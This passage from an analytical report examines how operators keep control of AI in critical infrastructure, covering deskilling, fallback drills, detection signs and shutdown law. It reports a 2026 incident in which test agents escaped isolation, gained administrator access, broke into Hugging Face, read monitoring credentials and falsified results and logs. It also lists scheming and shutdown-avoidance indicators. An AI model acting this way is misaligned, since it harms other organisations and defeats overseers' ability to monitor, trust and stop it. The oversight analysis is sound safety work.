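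AI may not have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from the waiting list. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. In reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating.

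A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
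|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after losing it than before they had used it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after losing the AI were 0.93 times the odds before they had it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate, 0.69, falls outside that range, so the Norwegian result is evidence against an equally large drop. However, the two studies used different AI products and counted different growths, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

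A rapid loss of skill among experienced doctors therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025. The trials don't show what happens over ten years, or to people who learn the job with AI from the start. Osmani's suggestion about habits also deserves more attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. A doctor might drop such a habit after a reminder, while a lost skill would need retraining.

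### From hospitals and cockpits to grids and warehouses

The doctors' task resembles the review of outage requests at CAISO. In both, experienced people look for rare problems with help from software that flags them, and a CAISO reviewer could also start checking only what the software flags. But the doctors still did unaided colonoscopies every week, while grid staff may face only a few serious emergencies in a career. If an AI also handled the minor disturbances, grid staff would lose most of the practice they now get.

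On a grid, automatic reserves and simple controllers must handle the first seconds after a large mistake. Staff take over for the following minutes and hours, deciding which plants to start and which customers to disconnect. If understanding the state of the system takes them about as long as the 15 to 30 minutes Bainbridge cites, the limits on the AI must hold for at least that long.

Supply chains leave more time for human approval. A planner can often hold a large order for an hour, so approving each one is realistic if there aren't too many. The skill at risk is knowledge of suppliers rather than quick reactions. Planners who haven't placed an order themselves for two years may no longer know which supplier keeps spare stock, or whom to phone on a Sunday. That knowledge may be hard to write down or practise on a simulator.

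### Practice, staffing and tests

Running without the AI at set times gives staff practice on the real system. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend that hospitals do this and audit performance separately with and without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in each shift.

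During this practice, the operator loses the AI's benefits. In the earlier invented example, an AI controlling 1 GW of power plants saves $1,500 an hour, so switching it off for an eight-hour shift costs $12,000. If each of five teams does this once a month, the cost is $720,000 a year. In a hospital, the practice might harm patients, since the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found fewer polyps without AI. It may also not be enough to maintain skills. Doctors did almost half of the Polish colonoscopies after the AI's introduction without it (648 of 1,382), so if the AI did make them worse, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it.

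Some staff will practise manual control without being told to. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop staff from switching the process to manual.

Simulators let staff practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to create on purpose. According to Bainbridge, a crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but staff need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. The Air France investigators found that pilots knew the standard exercises so well that the exercises didn't test their reactions to the unexpected. Giving each of 40 staff five simulator days a year would take 200 working days, or roughly one full-time job, not counting instructors and equipment.

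Keeping enough people on duty costs more. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes slightly more than five people. At $150,000 each, that is about $770,000 a year. The five posts needed to check all 600 changes an hour would cost nearly $3.9 million a year, or about 30% of what the hypothetical AI saves. If people can watch a quiet screen attentively for only half an hour, they would have to rotate between tasks, and the operator might need even more staff.

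Finally, before giving the AI more authority, the operator can require staff to show that they can keep the system within its limits with the AI switched off. One pass is weak evidence that they can do so reliably. A team that fails one drill in ten still has about a 5% chance of passing 29 in a row, so the operator would need 29 straight passes to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1%, HSE's best figure, would take 299. Few operators will run that many drills, so the tests are more useful for finding obvious weaknesses than for proving reliability. They also delay the savings from the AI, and managers may be tempted to pass a team that did badly.

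### Making chemical plants prove their fallback

A proposal for the chemical industry would turn the ability to take over into something a plant has to demonstrate. Many safety plans say that staff will "switch to manual" if the AI fails. Under the proposal, a plant would have to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed error limits. The requirement has five parts:

- **Triggers.** The plant decides beforehand which events end the AI's authority, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable settings or a disagreement between the AI and what staff can see for themselves.
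- **Named roles.** Staff at the desks may switch the AI off without waiting for a specialist, and the shift supervisor decides how long it stays off.
- **A time limit.** The plant sets a target for reaching stable manual control, for example 30 minutes, and measures whether staff meet it.
- **A list of remaining tools.** Staff know which displays, alarms and diagrams still work when the AI is off.
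- **A careful return.** The AI first comes back as an adviser while people run the unit and compare its advice with their own decisions.

The proposal illustrates this with an imagined distillation column that has run with AI for three years. When staff switch the AI off, the alarm list becomes much noisier, neighbouring units are harder to coordinate, and one junior staff member has never run the column without it. Staff expect to regain stable control within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer. No industry-wide study shows how often real plants would have the same trouble. AI already controls some real equipment. For example, Yokogawa and JSR let a learning system run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, with separate safety systems still in place.

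An inspector would learn much more from a measured time and a record of who has taken part in drills than from a sentence in a manual. But the proposal doesn't estimate what the drills would cost, and switching off the AI in a hazardous plant is itself risky. A plant could begin with a simulator, then try a few hours of manual operation on one unit, and move to longer periods once it knows the short ones work. Grids would need a stricter version. Chemical plant staff who don't know what to do can often shut the plant down safely, but shutting down a grid cuts off its customers' power.

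### When oversight has become a formality

A very high approval rate is a warning sign, but it can also mean that the AI is usually right. To tell which, the operator needs a separate estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a later audit finds errors in 1% of its proposals, and staff approved 99.9% of them. Staff rejected only 0.1%, so they caught at most one error in ten.

Approval times are easier to interpret. If a careful check takes 30 seconds and one person approved 400 changes in an hour, that person wasn't checking carefully. The operator can also test staff with deliberately bad proposals, which it blocks before they reach any equipment. It shouldn't use many, because staff who see too many failures may stop trusting the system, as Bainbridge warned.

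Other signs appear in the records of who does what. Perhaps nobody has rejected a proposal or used the manual controls for a year, or the same two experienced people take part in every drill. The operator may also measure how well staff perform with the AI but never how well they perform without it.

Announced drills mainly show how staff perform when they have prepared. Surprise drills are better, but the Air France investigators noted that even in unscheduled inspections, crews know what the inspector expects and generally avoid showing bad habits. Unplanned failures provide more reliable evidence. Logs from the last time the AI stopped working on an ordinary night should show how long staff took to notice, what they did and whether they had to phone someone at home. If the AI has never been off since it was installed, the operator has no such record.

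## Detecting a loss of control and confirming it

Staff can take over from an AI only once they notice that something is wrong. Four signs deserve most of their attention, though each can also have an ordinary cause.

| Sign | Possible ordinary cause | A check that doesn't rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts outside its permissions | Someone widened the permissions without recording it | Compare the equipment's own list of commands with the approved permissions |
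| Its results differ from independent measurements | A meter is faulty or slow | Read a second meter, or phone the plant |
| Records are missing or altered | A disk filled up or a logging program crashed | Compare them with a copy stored where the AI can't write |
| An override has no effect | A communications link is down or a valve is stuck | Repeat the order by another route and watch the meter |

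Suppose the agent in the gas-plant case reports a total output of 600 MW, while meters on the lines leaving the plants add up to 540 MW. A few phone calls would show which figure is wrong. Anyone could also check the grid frequency at a wall socket, since it is almost the same everywhere on a grid, but this reveals only large errors. On the 20 GW grid used earlier to calculate limits, a 60 MW shortfall would initially lower the frequency by 0.025 Hz per second, and other plants would soon make up the difference.

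Staff also need to measure the outcome people want. Counting the households that still receive groceries, for example, would reveal that the delivery agent had dropped its remote customers.

A failed override is the most serious sign because it nearly meets the definition of losing control. Staff can test the override on a quiet day by ordering one plant to reduce its output by 5 MW, then watching the meter for a while to see whether the old setting returns.

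### Instruments the AI can influence

At 2:14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without any warning to the control room. Over the next hour and a half, three major power lines failed after sagging into trees. Staff at a neighbouring company phoned to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarm for it and said they had seen nothing. Computer support staff restarted a failed server but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Control-room staff recognised the problem at about 3:42 pm. Half an hour later, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

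At the regional coordinator, which was supposed to watch the wider grid, an analyst had turned off a monitoring program's automatic runs to correct an error and then forgotten to turn them back on. The program wasn't fully working again until just before the blackout spread.

The 2003 blackout is relevant to AI, even though AI played no part in it and nothing was hiding the faults, because a silent alarm system looks the same whether all is well or the alarms have failed. Automation bias makes it easy to assume that all is well. One remedy is to send a test alarm every few minutes, so that staff know something is wrong if one doesn't arrive.

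A test alarm is not enough if the AI, or an attacker working through it, can write to the display. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while staff saw recordings of normal readings. An operator therefore needs some instruments whose sensors, wiring and passwords are separate from the AI's, and a copy of the records that nobody can edit from the AI's network.

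The reasoning a language model writes out as it works through a problem is another possible source of evidence. OpenAI now uses automatic monitors to check this text for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, and the agents had described their plans very openly. Because the AI itself writes this text, meters and separate records are still necessary.

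### The July 2026 incident

The Hugging Face break-in began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off. The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
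| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents probing the internal network. Responders trace this to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal server. Responders find that agents had gained administrator control, rebuild the server and tighten access. Hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
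| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and attributes it to an autonomous AI system, without naming OpenAI |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity. Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

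OpenAI received useful warnings weeks before the break-in. On 27 June the alarm was real and responders correctly identified its source, but staff let the test continue. After the server crash, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how important the agents' message board was, although another team had seen an agent use one in May. The people deciding whether to stop the tests lacked information that colleagues already had, so better sensors alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

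The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July came more than eight days after the break-in began, and it concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. The secrets included login details for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these details to stop the tool from detecting their activity, but a monitoring system is not fully independent of an AI that can get its passwords.

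OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the incident by comparing records they had kept separately. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server. A power company could similarly compare its own figures with readings from a neighbouring company's meters.

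Finding every copy of the AI took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the internal model family that caused most of the activity. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. That version resembles the forgotten backup in the gas-plant case.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results in places, but the researchers saw only small-scale cases. In a summary with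 the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents altered some activity logs, but the researchers found no sign that the agents had changed the original records behind the transcripts. The agents mostly tried to fool an automatic grader and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The falsification was detectable because the agents could not reach the original records. The investigation was still limited, because the researchers spent six days at OpenAI, studied mainly 7–13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. An operator with months of logs from a language-model agent may also have to rely on AI agents that are often unreliable to read them.

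No infrastructure service was lost. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. A grid operator would be unlikely to ask agents to practise hacking with their safeguards off, but its control-room staff may also receive a correct alarm and wrongly decide that it can wait.

### Whether the agents were out of control

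Some experts think describing the agents as rogue hides a human failure. The security company Bitdefender blames OpenAI for not isolating its test system properly. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the incident was not really a case of AI running amok. Justin Cappos, a computer security researcher, says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless they are trained not to.

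OpenAI's findings partly support this view. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. During training, models had also received rewards for getting around restrictions.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that OpenAI left its models unattended for days and that they broke into another company while pursuing their objectives. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the incident a major warning shot.

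The two views are compatible. Negligence can explain how people lost control, and an agent that does what its training rewarded can still be hard to stop. The evidence about unsolved tasks also suggests that a task the AI can't complete within its limits is an early warning sign. In the trials of AI-controlled cooling, the rules sometimes left no permitted action. An operator could have the system report such conflicts to staff before an agent spends hours looking for a way around them.

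### When people suspect AI and the fault is ordinary

In November 2026, several large US services failed within days of one another. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for almost five hours. Outages at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency followed.

On 16 November, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said AI had probably caused the outages, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). He cited an unnamed person in the technology industry, and also said the outages were unrelated. In Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026), the director of national intelligence blamed companies and institutions updating old systems. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford,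 thought a common cause very unlikely but couldn't rule it out. The head of an AI security company called pure coincidence "statistically improbable".

That claim depends on how many systems one counts. Suppose 200 services are important enough to make national news, and each fails independently about once a year. Six or more would fail in about one week in five. With only 50 such services, that would happen about once in 40 years. There is no agreed list of such services, so the number of outages alone is weak evidence about their cause.

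The investigations so far point to ordinary faults. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) describes a preliminary report in which Microsoft attributes its outage to a software defect introduced in July. The defect stayed hidden until a routine switchover sent extra traffic through servers already short of capacity. At the worst point, more than 80% of those servers stopped responding. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause.

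FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the latest account of the flight stoppage on 1 December, as reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was installing a router and didn't know that its fibre-optic line was faulty. He forced the installation through, which flooded the network with messages. Old equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and 17 of the 22 regional control centres became unstable. The day after the stoppage, the FAA said it had no evidence of anything related to AI.

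Some details are still disputed. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The FAA's analysis is preliminary, and on 2 December the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation (Travel Noire, 2026, *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*). Neither explanation involves an AI acting against anyone's intentions.

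AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. Senator Mark Warner said that AI is finding security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies are under pressure to fix many at once, which strains their systems. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the flight stoppage well, since the router was part of a planned network upgrade. Even when rushed repairs cause an outage, switching off an AI wouldn't end it.

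A wrong suspicion can delay the repair. When the internet company Cloudflare had a major outage in November 2025, it first mistook the problem for a cyberattack, but the cause was a file that had doubled in size. TechnoMag's *Cloudflare Outage Caused by Oversized Database File* attributes the slow repair partly to this mistake.

The FAA acted before it knew the cause. It saw inconsistent data from two sites, in Arkansas and Texas, and blocked both, which helped to stabilise the network. Bedford later traced the fault to the Arkansas site. Blocking the Texas site was probably unnecessary, but waiting to find out which site was at fault could have prolonged the stoppage.

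### Why most alarms may be false

Even a very good detector will mostly raise false alarms if loss of control is rare. Suppose it happens on one day in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of cases but gives a false alarm on 1% of normal days. Over 100,000 days, it catches 99 of the 100 real cases and gives 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 days, so only about one alarm in 11 is real.

A second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. The table assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and completely independent of it.

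| How often loss of control happens | Chance it is real after one alarm | Chance it is real after both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

A second program that reads the same log as the first might add almost nothing, because the two are not independent. Requiring both alarms also raises the share of real cases missed from 1% to about 2%.

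These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often an AI in a control room would escape control. The assumed detector is probably better than a real one would be. A detector that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so a daily false-alarm rate of 1% allows only about seven false alarms per million checks. An AI that works against its overseers might also avoid the behavior the detector measures, so a 99% detection rate in tests with accidental faults may not apply to it.

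The sensible response to a first alarm is cheap and reversible. Staff can suspend the AI's power to change settings, save the records and phone the plants. In the earlier example, an AI controlling 1 GW of plants saves $1,500 an hour, so suspending it for four hours costs $6,000. If one alarm in 11 is real, each real case caught costs $66,000. About four alarms a year would cost about $24,000, far less than a serious blackout.

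Expensive steps, such as cutting the control network and running the plants by telephone, should usually wait for confirmation. For the two operators facing a possible $50 billion disaster, the threshold for stopping the AI was a 0.4% chance of disaster with a good fallback and a 24% chance without one. If every real loss of control led to that disaster, a single alarm with a 9% chance of being real would be enough for the operator with the fallback, but not for the other. A second independent alarm would raise the chance to 91%, enough for both.

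Waiting for confirmation is safe only while the limits on the AI's authority hold. Staff also need to take every alarm seriously, which is difficult after ten false ones. Making the low-disruption response automatic would help, because staff would not have to decide each time whether the alarm deserves attention.

### Warning levels and missing thresholds

Two research organisations have proposed ways to recognise a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. They list seven indicators:

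- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control;
- deceiving people;
- avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring resources or access without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations;
- drifting away from the intended behaviour over time.

The report then sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, there are no indicators. At level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrections don't work.

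The July incident is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents gained access without permission, coordinated to get around human control, falsified records and harmed another company's working systems, which suggests level 4. The scale is probably more useful to a government following AI as a whole than to control room staff during an incident. It doesn't define words such as "widespread" and "sporadic" numerically, and an operator with one AI system can't wait for a pattern across several.

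*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Detection relies mainly on developers testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

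Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree with developers and others on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, share information, and consider requiring companies to report incidents. They also recommend that developers write rules for escalating a warning and practise using them. The July incident supports this recommendation for developers, because on 27 June it was on-call staff who decided to let the test continue.

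OpenAI has since adopted a 30-minute threshold. If staff can't establish within that time that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is easy to justify for a test, which can run again later, but a grid operator might apply the same rule only to steps that don't endanger the power supply.

Operators don't have to wait for an international definition before writing thresholds for their own equipment. For the gas-plant agent, they might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

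1. If the agent's figures differ from the independent meters by more than 5% for five minutes, the agent automatically loses the power to change settings, and staff phone the plants.
2. If the plants confirm the difference and nobody can explain it within 15 minutes, staff move to the fallback.
3. If a stop order produces no change at the meters within one minute and a second order by another route also fails, staff treat it as a loss of control without waiting for more evidence.

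The operator can test the first rule on a year of past meter readings before relying on it. If the rule would have removed the agent's authority every week, either the meters need repair or 5% is too strict.

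## Who may order the AI switched off, and what the law requires

Three parties might switch off an AI that helps run an essential service. The operator controls the equipment. The AI's developer, or the cloud company that hosts it, controls the computers it runs on, unless the operator runs its own copy. The state usually controls neither the equipment nor the computers, but it may be able to give orders to those who do.

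| | What it can switch off | What others may order it to do | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI's access to its equipment, and any copy on its own computers | Keep the service within safety and reliability rules | Whether other operators have the same fault |
| Developer or cloud host | The model on its own servers, for one customer or for all | Restrict or withdraw the model | What the AI is connected to at the customer's site, and what happens there when it stops |
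| State | Usually nothing directly | Withdraw an order that a court finds unlawful | Most of what happens at either company, unless someone reports it |

In the gas-plant case, staff could cut the agent's link to the plants without asking anyone. If the agent ran on its developer's servers, the developer could stop it too, and might notice that two copies were sending requests when staff knew of only one. But the developer wouldn't know whether the plants could run safely without the agent. If the operator ran the model on its own computers, the developer couldn't stop it.

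The operator is therefore the natural party to act first. The other two matter most when the operator hasn't noticed the fault or won't act, or when the same model is failing in many places at once.

### Grid standards written for people

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid, and US regulators approve and enforce them. Its main standards on who runs the grid deal with people and results, and don't single out AI. Grid operators must staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified people. These certified staff must act to keep their part of the grid reliable, and can give orders, called operating instructions, to power plants and distribution companies. The recipient must comply unless the order is physically impossible, unsafe, harmful to equipment or illegal.

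NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, so an AI probably can't issue one itself. Control-room staff can order a company to raise a plant's output to 300 MW, and the company breaks the standard if its AI keeps lowering it. It is less clear that the staff could order the company to switch off the AI, because the definition is about the state of grid equipment.

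One of NERC's security standards comes closer to a shutdown duty. It requires operators to be able to detect and cut off suppliers' remote connections to their more important control systems. Cutting a connection would stop an AI that a supplier runs from outside, but not one installed on the operator's own computers. If Kroposki is right that North American rules keep cloud services out of control rooms, an AI that controlled grid equipment would have to be installed locally.

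The US energy secretary can order emergency measures once the president has declared a grid security emergency. The legal definition covers malicious electronic acts, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and physical attacks. That might include an AI agent corrupted by an attacker, but probably not one given a badly chosen goal. The secretary also has an older power to act on electricity shortages from almost any cause, but it concerns who generates and delivers electricity, not which software they use.

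### How Montana dropped its shutdown duty

Montana came close to giving operators a general duty to be able to switch AI off. An amended draft from the Montana Legislature still shows the original wording of Senate Bill 212, which had three requirements for anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure:

- They had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".
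- When shutting the AI down fully, they had to consider the disruption this might cause.
- They had to write a risk management policy, review it every year and test it. The policy had to include a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI.

The third requirement was the most demanding, because an operator can always cut a cable but can only pass a test of running without the AI if it has kept the staff and tools to do so. The draft didn't define a reasonable time. A single figure for all infrastructure would have been hard to choose, since a grid fault can do harm within seconds, while bad orders for medicine may take days to do so.

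The enacted law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), removed all three. The operator must develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as that of the US standards institute NIST. It writes the policy after it starts using the AI, with no deadline and no duty to test anything. A plan it prepared under federal rules counts as compliance.

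The law also covers fewer systems than the original draft. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define. Other US laws often use the term for decisions about individuals, such as loans and jobs, so a court might question whether setting a valve counts. The law excludes AI meant for narrow procedural tasks. It also excludes most chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations, as long as an acceptable-use policy bans unlawful content.

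A less obvious change may matter more in the long run. The act mainly protects the right to own and use computers, which the state may restrict only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The first draft's examples of such an interest included ensuring that people could shut down an AI and return the facility to human control, but the enacted law instead lists ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a shutdown order in court, but it would have had an easier case under the first draft.

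Other states may require even less. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, offers a version of the law called the *Right to Compute Act*. It has no section on infrastructure, so a state that adopted it unchanged would require neither a shutdown capability nor a policy. The model bill still lists the policy as a compelling interest, but that helps only if the state passes a separate law requiring one. Any legislature could add Montana's original duties back.

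In September 2026, Oregon's governor ordered officials to develop safeguards for the AI that the state buys and to consider a "kill switch" for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A purchasing rule could cover narrow controllers as easily as chatbots, but not a private utility's equipment.

### California's approval bill

California's Senate Bill 833 would have relied on human approval before an AI acted, rather than on a switch to turn it off. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB833 Compare Versions* (2025) shows that the bill began in February 2025 as a one-sentence statement of intent to ban AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. By July, it required state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the AI in real time and approve each action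 beforehand.

It also contained a large exception. The agency's own oversight staff could review the AI's actions periodically instead if they found that approval would be "substantially disruptive" to its operation. Checking every action of a fast AI takes several people, so an agency could easily claim disruption. The exception would have been most likely to apply to the fastest systems, which are the hardest to correct afterwards.

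The bill covered only state agencies. It might have applied to the state's water project or its traffic systems, but not to private power companies, and probably not to CAISO, which is a non-profit corporation. It didn't require anyone to be able to run the service without the AI.

An earlier version of SB 833 would have required reports of AI failures, within four hours if there was a continuing urgent threat to the public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), the author agreed to drop that part, partly because it might conflict with other bills, and this seems to have removed the industry's main objection. The Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0, but it then stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which examines what bills would cost. The committee put it on hold in August 2025 and again on 13 August 2026,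 according to GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026). The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### Europe's stop button

The EU AI Act requires what Montana removed, at least for some systems. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the provider, usually the company that develops it, intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

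Under the Act, the organisation using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the AI presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system.

How much infrastructure AI it covers is uncertain, because two parts of the Act describe safety components differently. The legal definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover an agent that sets the output of power plants. The preamble describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. On that reading, an AI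 is less likely to count as a safety component if a grid depends on it to operate.

A safe state is also hard to define for a grid, because an AI that balances a grid can't just stop, as a pump can. It has to hand over control to something else. Article 14 requires the AI to halt safely, but it doesn't require the operator to show that it can keep supplying customers for three days afterward.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. They generally cover systems already in use by then only if the design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. An operator that installs an AI controller in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

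### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main US proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is aimed at developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would write the detailed rules.

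Four kinds of event would count as a "covered incident", provided they happened outside structured testing:

1. The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
3. It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
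4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure.

Only the second requires harm. If the gas-plant agent ran on a covered model, even version A, the 40-minute fault, might qualify because the agent kept sending targets after staff had told it to stop. Version D, the blackout that followed bad advice, might qualify under the second. The bill's definition of loss of control is therefore closer to the UN panel's than to definitions based on how hard it is to recover.

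The homeland security secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its operating data. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks the company's compliance.

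Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order could cost it nearly 15 times what the model brings in.

### What the bill asks about infrastructure

The bill instructs the department to consider the risk that slowing or stopping a model "could disrupt critical infrastructure". The department must also consider requiring graduated responses, including moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

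Both instructions apply to the department when it writes the general rules, but the part of the bill that covers emergency orders doesn't repeat them. An order has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A secretary could probably also consider the damage from the shutdown, but this part of the bill doesn't require it. It also sets no minimum notice for a hospital or utility that uses the model, no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

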